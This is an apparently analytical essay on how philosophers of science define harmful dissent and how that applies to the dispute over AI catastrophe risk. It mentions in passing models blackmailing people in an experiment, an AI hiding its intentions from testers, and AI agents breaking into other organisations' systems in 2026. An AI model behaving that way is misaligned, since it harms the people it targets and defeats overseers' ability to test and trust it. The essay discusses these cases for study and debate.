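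When an author said that climate change was a serious risk, 88 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, compared with 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author played down the risk, the second group was more willing than the first to accept him.

This can be rational. Someone who is sure that the climate is warming has some reason to doubt the competence of a scientist who denies it. Diethelm and McKee's definition of a fake expert even invites this reasoning. But a sign applied this way gives the reader no new evidence. A reader who dismisses Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun as a fake expert because of what he says about extinction can't then use the dismissal as evidence about extinction.

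Kahan and his colleagues didn't ask about AI, and the two groups may not divide over it the same way. But their result shows that giving scorers full information about someone's credentials won't make them agree.

### When one list treats the other as a symptom

Written instructions can also favor one side. In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026) classified TikTok comments using a codebook with seven categories of climate misinformation. One category covers claims that climate scientists and campaigners are "alarmist, biased, wrong, hypocritical, corrupt, and/or politically motivated".

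Under this codebook, accusing climate campaigners of alarmism counts as misinformation. A scientist who said a campaigner had exaggerated a study would risk that label even if the scientist was right. A critic who applied an alarmism checklist to the climate movement would likewise be showing a symptom of denial. The similar label in ClimateCheck 2026, on which scorers agreed poorly, comes from a 2021 taxonomy that Cook helped to write.

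The category is easier to defend for climate change than it would be for AI. Attacks on climate scientists as a group have long been part of organised denial, so they may well be more common in misinformation than in honest criticism. An AI codebook with such a category would assume the answer to the question in dispute. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* would count as misinformation before anyone had examined its evidence, because it accuses risk proponents of exaggerating. A codebook written by the other side could do the same to Yampolskiy by listing "calls critics deniers" as a category.

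Good agreement between scorers wouldn't reveal this problem. Two people who applied Gao and colleagues' codebook to 100 comments reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, which is high for this kind of work. This shows that they understood the categories similarly, but not that the comments they labelled were false. The program that classified the rest of the comments agreed with them less, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.55.

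### A blinded test for texts about AI

None of these studies tested the lists on texts about AI risk, so their results apply to the AI risk dispute only by analogy. Perhaps nobody has tested the lists on such texts.

A direct test can't begin by sorting texts into right and wrong views about extinction, because nobody knows which are which. It could use arguments about smaller matters that people can already check, such as what a survey found, what an opponent wrote, or whether a forecast came true. One version would go like this:

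1. Researchers collect 200 short passages, half from risk proponents and half from risk sceptics. Each draws a conclusion from a source that others can look up.
2. A panel with members from both sides and from neither reads the sources and decides whether each passage represents them fairly and draws a reasonable conclusion. The panel doesn't use either checklist. The researchers keep collecting until each side has 50 good passages and 50 bad ones.
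3. The researchers remove names, employers and publishers. For some passages they also write a twin with the same reasoning and the opposite conclusion. One might argue that researchers aren't worried about extinction because few name it as their greatest worry, and its twin that they aren't worried about misinformation for the same reason.
4. Scorers first state their own views on AI risk. At random, some receive the denialism list, some the alarmism list, some both and some neither. They don't learn how many passages are bad, and nobody sees both twins.
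5. Scorers with a list mark which signs are present. All the scorers then judge whether the reasoning is sound.

The researchers would publish their analysis plan beforehand. For each sign, they would report how well the scorers agreed and how often the sign appeared in bad and good passages, with separate figures for proponents' and sceptics' texts. If a sign appeared in 60 of the 100 bad passages and 30 of the 100 good ones, its likelihood ratio would be 2, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 2.8. That would show that the sign helps distinguish bad passages from good ones, but it would not be enough to rank the sign precisely against others.

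Comparing scorers who have a list with scorers who don't would show whether the lists help. If people with a list rejected more of the bad passages but also more of the good ones, the list might only have made them more suspicious. Pairs of passages that make the same argument, one for danger and one for safety, would reveal partisanship. A scorer who found cherry-picking only in the argument for danger would be responding to its conclusion.

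Language models could score thousands of passages cheaply, but they shouldn't replace the human scorers. Models may be able to identify the writers of well-known passages from their training data, and the companies that build the best models have a stake in the dispute. Human scorers would recognise some famous passages too, so the researchers should ask afterwards which ones they recognised and repeat the analysis without them.

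Even a successful test would cover only arguments that people can check today. A sign that works well on claims about surveys and past forecasts might work less well on claims about superintelligence, which readers can't check against a source.

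## Defining bad dissent without a list of tactics

Some philosophers of science define bad dissent by who would suffer if the dissenters were wrong and whether the research behind the dissent broke accepted standards, rather than by how the dissenters argue. A company could avoid every tactic on the denialism list, writing politely and quoting its opponents fairly, and still mislead people with a badly designed study.

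In their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann call dissent "normatively inappropriate" if it brings none of the benefits that make even mistaken dissent useful, such as exposing weak points in a theory. Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, quotes their demand for criteria that reliably identify such dissent and exclude legitimate dissent. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that no existing criterion does both.

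### Motives, replies and rules

Bad faith is a poor criterion for bad dissent, because it is hard to prove and people with bad motives sometimes raise useful objections. A financial interest may suggest bad faith, but ignoring everyone who has one would also exclude mainstream scientists, as Furman explains in a review, *The Fight against Doubt*. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has invested in alternative energy.

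Another possible criterion is whether dissenters respond to criticism. The philosopher Helen Longino proposed that scientific communities should take criticism seriously and change their views when it is sound. *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People* extends this rule to dissenters, who must revise their objections when they receive a compelling reply. The rule would count against someone who repeats a refuted argument for decades. But somebody has to decide whether the reply was compelling, and the two sides usually disagree about that.

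The third candidate, breaking shared standards, has a similar weakness. Two groups can accept the same rule but disagree about whether anyone has broken it, because one sees a signal in the data where the other sees noise. Zamora Bonilla (2020) notes in another review, *The Fight Against Doubt*, that scientists often agree on their standards only because the standards are so broad.

Zamora Bonilla doubts that anyone needs a strict definition. People manage most of social life with concepts learned from examples, and they could learn to recognise bad dissent by its resemblance to known cases. That may work when a new case is very similar to an old one. In the dispute over AI, however, some critics compare the companies to the tobacco industry because they think the companies are hiding a catastrophe, and others make the same comparison because they think the companies are inventing one, so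 resemblance alone does little to identify bad dissent.

### Four conditions based on the cost of error

*Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) bases its definition of bad dissent on inductive risk, the harm that follows from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued in 1953 that the evidence we require should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

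When the hypothesis is that a product causes harm, the two possible mistakes usually hurt different people. If we wrongly accept the hypothesis, the manufacturer loses sales, which Biddle and Leuschner call a producer risk. If we wrongly reject it, people go on using a harmful product, which is a public risk. Dissent from a hypothesis is "epistemically detrimental", meaning that it impedes the growth of knowledge, if it meets all four of these conditions:

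1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research guards against producer risks and tolerates public ones.
4. The people who would suffer from one kind of mistake are mostly not those who would suffer from the other.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrates the second and third conditions. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm to health, and none of the industry-funded studies did. The chemical is suspected of causing harm because it resembles oestrogen, but some of the industry's researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This choice made a false alarm less likely and a missed danger much more likely. It also broke experts' written rule that researchers should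 choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

Miller shows that the tobacco industry's long campaign meets all four conditions. Smokers and the people around them fell ill and died, the research relied on dubious standards, the companies made large profits at the expense of public health, and the public bore most of the harm.

Biddle and Leuschner also explain why the consequences of a mistake matter to science itself. Someone who uses poor methods to reject Einstein's theory that simultaneity is relative is doing bad science. But no industry would lose money if Einstein was right, so nobody promotes the objection and physicists can ignore it. Climate scientists have had to answer the same objections repeatedly, sometimes before Congress, because think tanks and politicians spread them. The harm therefore depends partly on how a society funds and publicises research.

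De Melo-Martín and Intemann replied with two counterexamples: denial that HIV causes AIDS, and claims that childhood vaccines are unsafe. Both are among the clearest cases of harmful dissent, but they threaten drug companies' profits rather than favouring producers over the public, so they don't meet the third condition. This doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who said that meeting all four conditions was enough to make dissent harmful, not that all harmful dissent would meet them. But their test has limited use because it misses two of the best-known cases.

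Other philosophers have tried to repair the definition. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (Le Bihan and Amadi, 2017) treats skewed research and effective publicity as the core of the problem, and severe consequences and hidden agendas as factors that help bad dissent in some circumstances. *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science* (Paetkau, 2024) keeps the four conditions but, instead of requiring dissent to meet them all, has people judge how far it meets each one and then consider the four together. HIV denial could then count as very harmful because of its consequences and poor methods, even though it doesn't favour producers. But two people who agree about each condition can still reach different verdicts if they weigh them differently.

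### Miller's three conditions

Miller replaced the four conditions with three, and dissent is inappropriate if it fails any one of them:

- Political legitimacy. The process that produces the dissenting view, and leads governments to act on it, must be legitimate. This could mean banning massive lobbying and giving the public adequate representation.
- Fairness. The risks of acting on the dissenting view must fall fairly on different groups in society.
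- Workable evidential thresholds. The dissenters' standard of evidence must allow researchers to reach meaningful conclusions, and the dissenters must not knowingly choose a standard that is likely to rule out a particular result.

The third condition leaves some room for values. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5 per cent of the time. Miller thinks 4.6 or 6 per cent would have worked as well, and that 7 per cent might be better when testing whether a substance is harmful. A threshold of 45 per cent would be useless because researchers would accept results barely distinguishable from chance.

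His example of an unworkable standard is a 2001 experiment on corn genetically modified to contain a toxin against rootworms. Almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn died after eight days. The industry researcher then ran a second experiment, stopped recording after seven days, and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs. A reader who saw only the second experiment might find nothing wrong with its statistics.

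This condition also avoids a weakness in Biddle and Leuschner's appeal to conventional standards, which may themselves favour industry. In *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Ohnesorge (2020) argues that researchers should treat such conventions as provisional and test whether they work. In one case he discusses, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of an industry-funded calculation of deaths from vinyl chloride because only the study that had proposed the link supported it. Asking for independent evidence is normally good practice, but toxicologists later considered their field's acceptance of Doll's result a failure.

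Fairness is the most debatable of the three conditions, because a view can distribute risks unfairly and still be true. Miller replies that value judgements shape research, so bad values produce flawed claims. This is convincing when the values affected the study, as they did when the researcher stopped counting dead ladybugs, but less so for a claim such as "AI systems will remain under human control", whose truth doesn't depend on who would profit from it. If a view distributes risks unfairly, that is a better reason not to base a policy on it than to think it false.

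Another difficulty, which Miller recognises, is that the two sides may disagree about the risks themselves. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS claim that the treatments cause the symptoms, so they think treating patients imposes an unfair risk, while doctors think withholding treatment does. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa accepted the deniers' view, which Furman says led to 330,000 avoidable deaths.

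In such cases Miller would apply the fairness condition using whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. Knowledge best explains a consensus when the researchers mean the same things by their terms, share basic assumptions, and come from varied backgrounds, and when several independent kinds of evidence seem to agree. The medical consensus on HIV meets these conditions, and Miller attributes the dissent mainly to a few scientists' personal investment in their theory and to political support.

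Sometimes neither the dissent nor the consensus counts as knowledge. Miller argues that Copernicus guessed correctly that the Earth goes round the Sun but didn't know it, since he couldn't explain why the Earth seems to stand still. The opposing consensus wasn't knowledge either, because the Church had blocked the alternatives.

### Whether to discourage bad dissent

Even a perfect definition wouldn't show what to do about bad dissent. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), the philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann argued that "targeting" it is misguided and dangerous. Targeting means any attempt to discourage dissent, for example by leaving it out of reports, refusing to publish it or discrediting the people behind it. Calling someone a denier is a clear example of discrediting. They think the real problem is the false belief that governments need a scientific consensus before they can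 act. They also warn that targeting may silence useful critics and weaken people's ability to challenge research that serves special interests.

*In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* (Nash, 2018) replied that targeting is sometimes reasonable. Nash's thesis, *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* (2019), gives a version of the argument in which a man called León strongly opposes a ban on smoking at work. León values smokers' liberty, has read that experts are deeply divided, and thinks it unlikely that second-hand smoke raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 15 to 20 per cent. When he learns that only a handful of putative experts reject the claim, he comes to consider it extremely likely and weakly supports the ban. His values haven't changed, but he has a more accurate idea of what experts believe.

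Nash adds that leaving bad dissent alone is also dangerous, since dissenters can intimidate people too. Biddle and Leuschner cite research suggesting that climate scientists may have understated their findings for fear that critics would call them alarmist. They admit this is uncertain, but if it is true, accusations of alarmism can distort science just as accusations of denialism can.

Nash's argument supports correcting false reports of expert opinion more clearly than it supports attacking dissenters. It also assumes that experts have a fairly reliable view to report, as they did on second-hand smoke. Experts disagree enormously about the probability of extinction from AI, so giving León an accurate report of their views would mean correcting confident people on both sides.

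### Doubts about an AI catastrophe

The philosophers developed their conditions for subjects such as tobacco, medicine and the climate, and might dispute the results of applying those conditions to AI.

Suppose the hypothesis is that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. One problem comes up immediately, because de Melo-Martín and Intemann define dissent as disagreement with a widely accepted scientific claim, and AI researchers have reached no consensus on catastrophe. If we set that aside, Biddle and Leuschner's conditions give different results for different sceptics:

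| Condition | Tobacco companies | AI companies and investors who play down catastrophe | Present-harm critics who doubt catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong rejection would be severe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The research breaks established standards | Yes | Seldom, because few standards exist | Seldom, for the same reason |
| It favours producers over the public | Yes | Yes, if they oppose precautions | No, if they want stricter rules for AI companies |
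| The risks fall on different parties | Yes | Only partly | Only partly |

The second condition fits AI worst. Toxicologists could point to a written rule about which rats to use, but no comparable body of experts has established how much evidence should persuade us that a future system will stay under control. Many doubts about AI also don't come from research. According to *Why They Disagree*, Marc Andreessen's case rests on premises such as that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also calls the warnings contradictory, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a bug or a blindly followed rule to derail it. That argument is weak, since a system could be very good at pursuing a goal that its designers had specified badly, but making a weak argument doesn't break a rule about how to conduct a study.

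The third condition fits Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, better than it fits Gary Marcus or other critics who want AI companies to face more restrictions. But as the HIV example suggests, a view can be harmful without meeting this condition. If the danger is real, an unpaid critic who persuades a government to ignore it could do as much damage as an investor.

The fourth condition is harder to judge. Tobacco executives could avoid lung cancer by not smoking, but AI executives would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, so they have a stronger personal reason to get the answer right. They would still receive far more of the benefits than other people. To use invented figures, a founder who would gain $10 billion from a system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone might accept that risk, but everyone else would run the same risk for a much smaller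 gain. Developers could also escape the worst effects of a smaller disaster, such as an AI attack on another country's hospitals, which would make their position more like that of the tobacco companies.

Miller's conditions are a little easier to apply. Massive lobbying against safety rules would make the process illegitimate, even if the lobbyists were right about the danger. The condition on evidential thresholds would rule out a sceptic who knowingly accepts only a catastrophe as proof, but not one like Sebastian Benthall, who asks for evidence that researchers could collect now.

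### Warnings of an AI catastrophe

These conditions all concern dissenters, so applying them to risk proponents means reversing the two mistakes. For a proponent, the harmful mistake is to accept a danger that isn't there and persuade governments to act on it. Strict limits on AI could delay new medicines and slow economic growth. They could also concentrate power, for instance if only a few licensed companies could build advanced systems or if a government monitored everyone's computers to enforce a ban.

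These harms could be severe, so mistaken warnings can meet a reversed version of the first condition. The harms would also fall unevenly. An unnecessary ban would deprive everyone of future medicines, including the campaigners who won it, but someone already seriously ill may lose the only treatment that would have come in time. People in poor countries might lose more from slower growth than the mostly well-off people who campaign for the ban.

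It is harder to say which side favours producers because, as Miller observes, the answer depends on whether they make the problem or the solution. Drug companies make the treatments for AIDS, so denying that HIV causes AIDS hurts them. Leading AI companies build the systems that people fear and also present themselves as able to build them safely. Since some rules would hurt these companies and others might help them, anyone who claims that warnings serve the industry needs to specify which policy the warnings support.

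Risk proponents can also set unworkable thresholds. Someone who treats all misbehaviour by an AI as proof of danger, and all good behaviour as proof that the AI is hiding its intentions, has ruled out a reassuring result in advance. That person fails Miller's third condition, as the ladybug researcher did. An AI system might behave well to deceive its testers, but a proponent who believes this should say what test could detect the deception and what result would count against that belief.

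Anthropic's blackmail experiment is a less clear case. Revising the prompts until two models misbehaved would violate this condition if the experiment were meant to estimate how often models blackmail people, but not if it were meant to show that they can.

### When the size of the risk is the dispute

Under Miller's fairness condition, the judgment of both sides depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would remove the risk of extinction but delay treatments that would have saved 20 million lives, an invented figure. The comparison counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

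| Probability of extinction without the pause | Expected deaths from continuing | Deaths from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 20 million |
| 0.25% | 20 million | 20 million |
| 5% | 400 million | 20 million |

If the risk is 0.01 per cent, the upper limit of Yann LeCun's reported estimate, the pause would cause many more deaths than it was expected to prevent, so a warning that led to it would unfairly burden the sick. At 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, continuing would impose the unfair burden instead. Each side could honestly accuse the other of gambling with people's lives, as doctors and HIV deniers did.

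The break-even risk depends on guesses about medicine and about whether a pause would work. If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even risk would rise from 0.25 to 2.5 per cent. People who object to imposing any risk of death without consent could call continued development unfair even at 0.01 per cent. However, someone who dies waiting for a delayed treatment hasn't consented to the pause either.

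Miller's way of settling disagreements about risk doesn't favor either side here. Researchers use terms such as "catastrophe" and "artificial general intelligence" in different ways, and much of the case for or against extinction rests on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Both sides include people from varied backgrounds, but neither has a consensus that is best explained by knowledge. This dispute is closer to Copernicus's situation than to the dispute over HIV, since one side may be right without yet knowing it.

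Miller's method works better for smaller claims. The evidence that AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 comes from several companies and from records of what the agents did. Someone who denied the break-ins to defeat a safety rule would be imposing a risk on the public despite good evidence that they happened. Citing them as proof that extinction was nearly certain would go well beyond the evidence, and any policy based on that certainty could also impose unfair burdens.

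In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott thinks that Miller's criteria can identify flagrant cases but that people will disagree about whether harder ones meet them, as they still do about chemicals such as bisphenol A. For the harder cases, he recommends identifying the value judgements in the dispute and managing them openly. In the AI dispute, that would mean asking a sceptic how large a risk of extinction would justify delaying a cure, and asking a proponent how many delayed cures would be too many.
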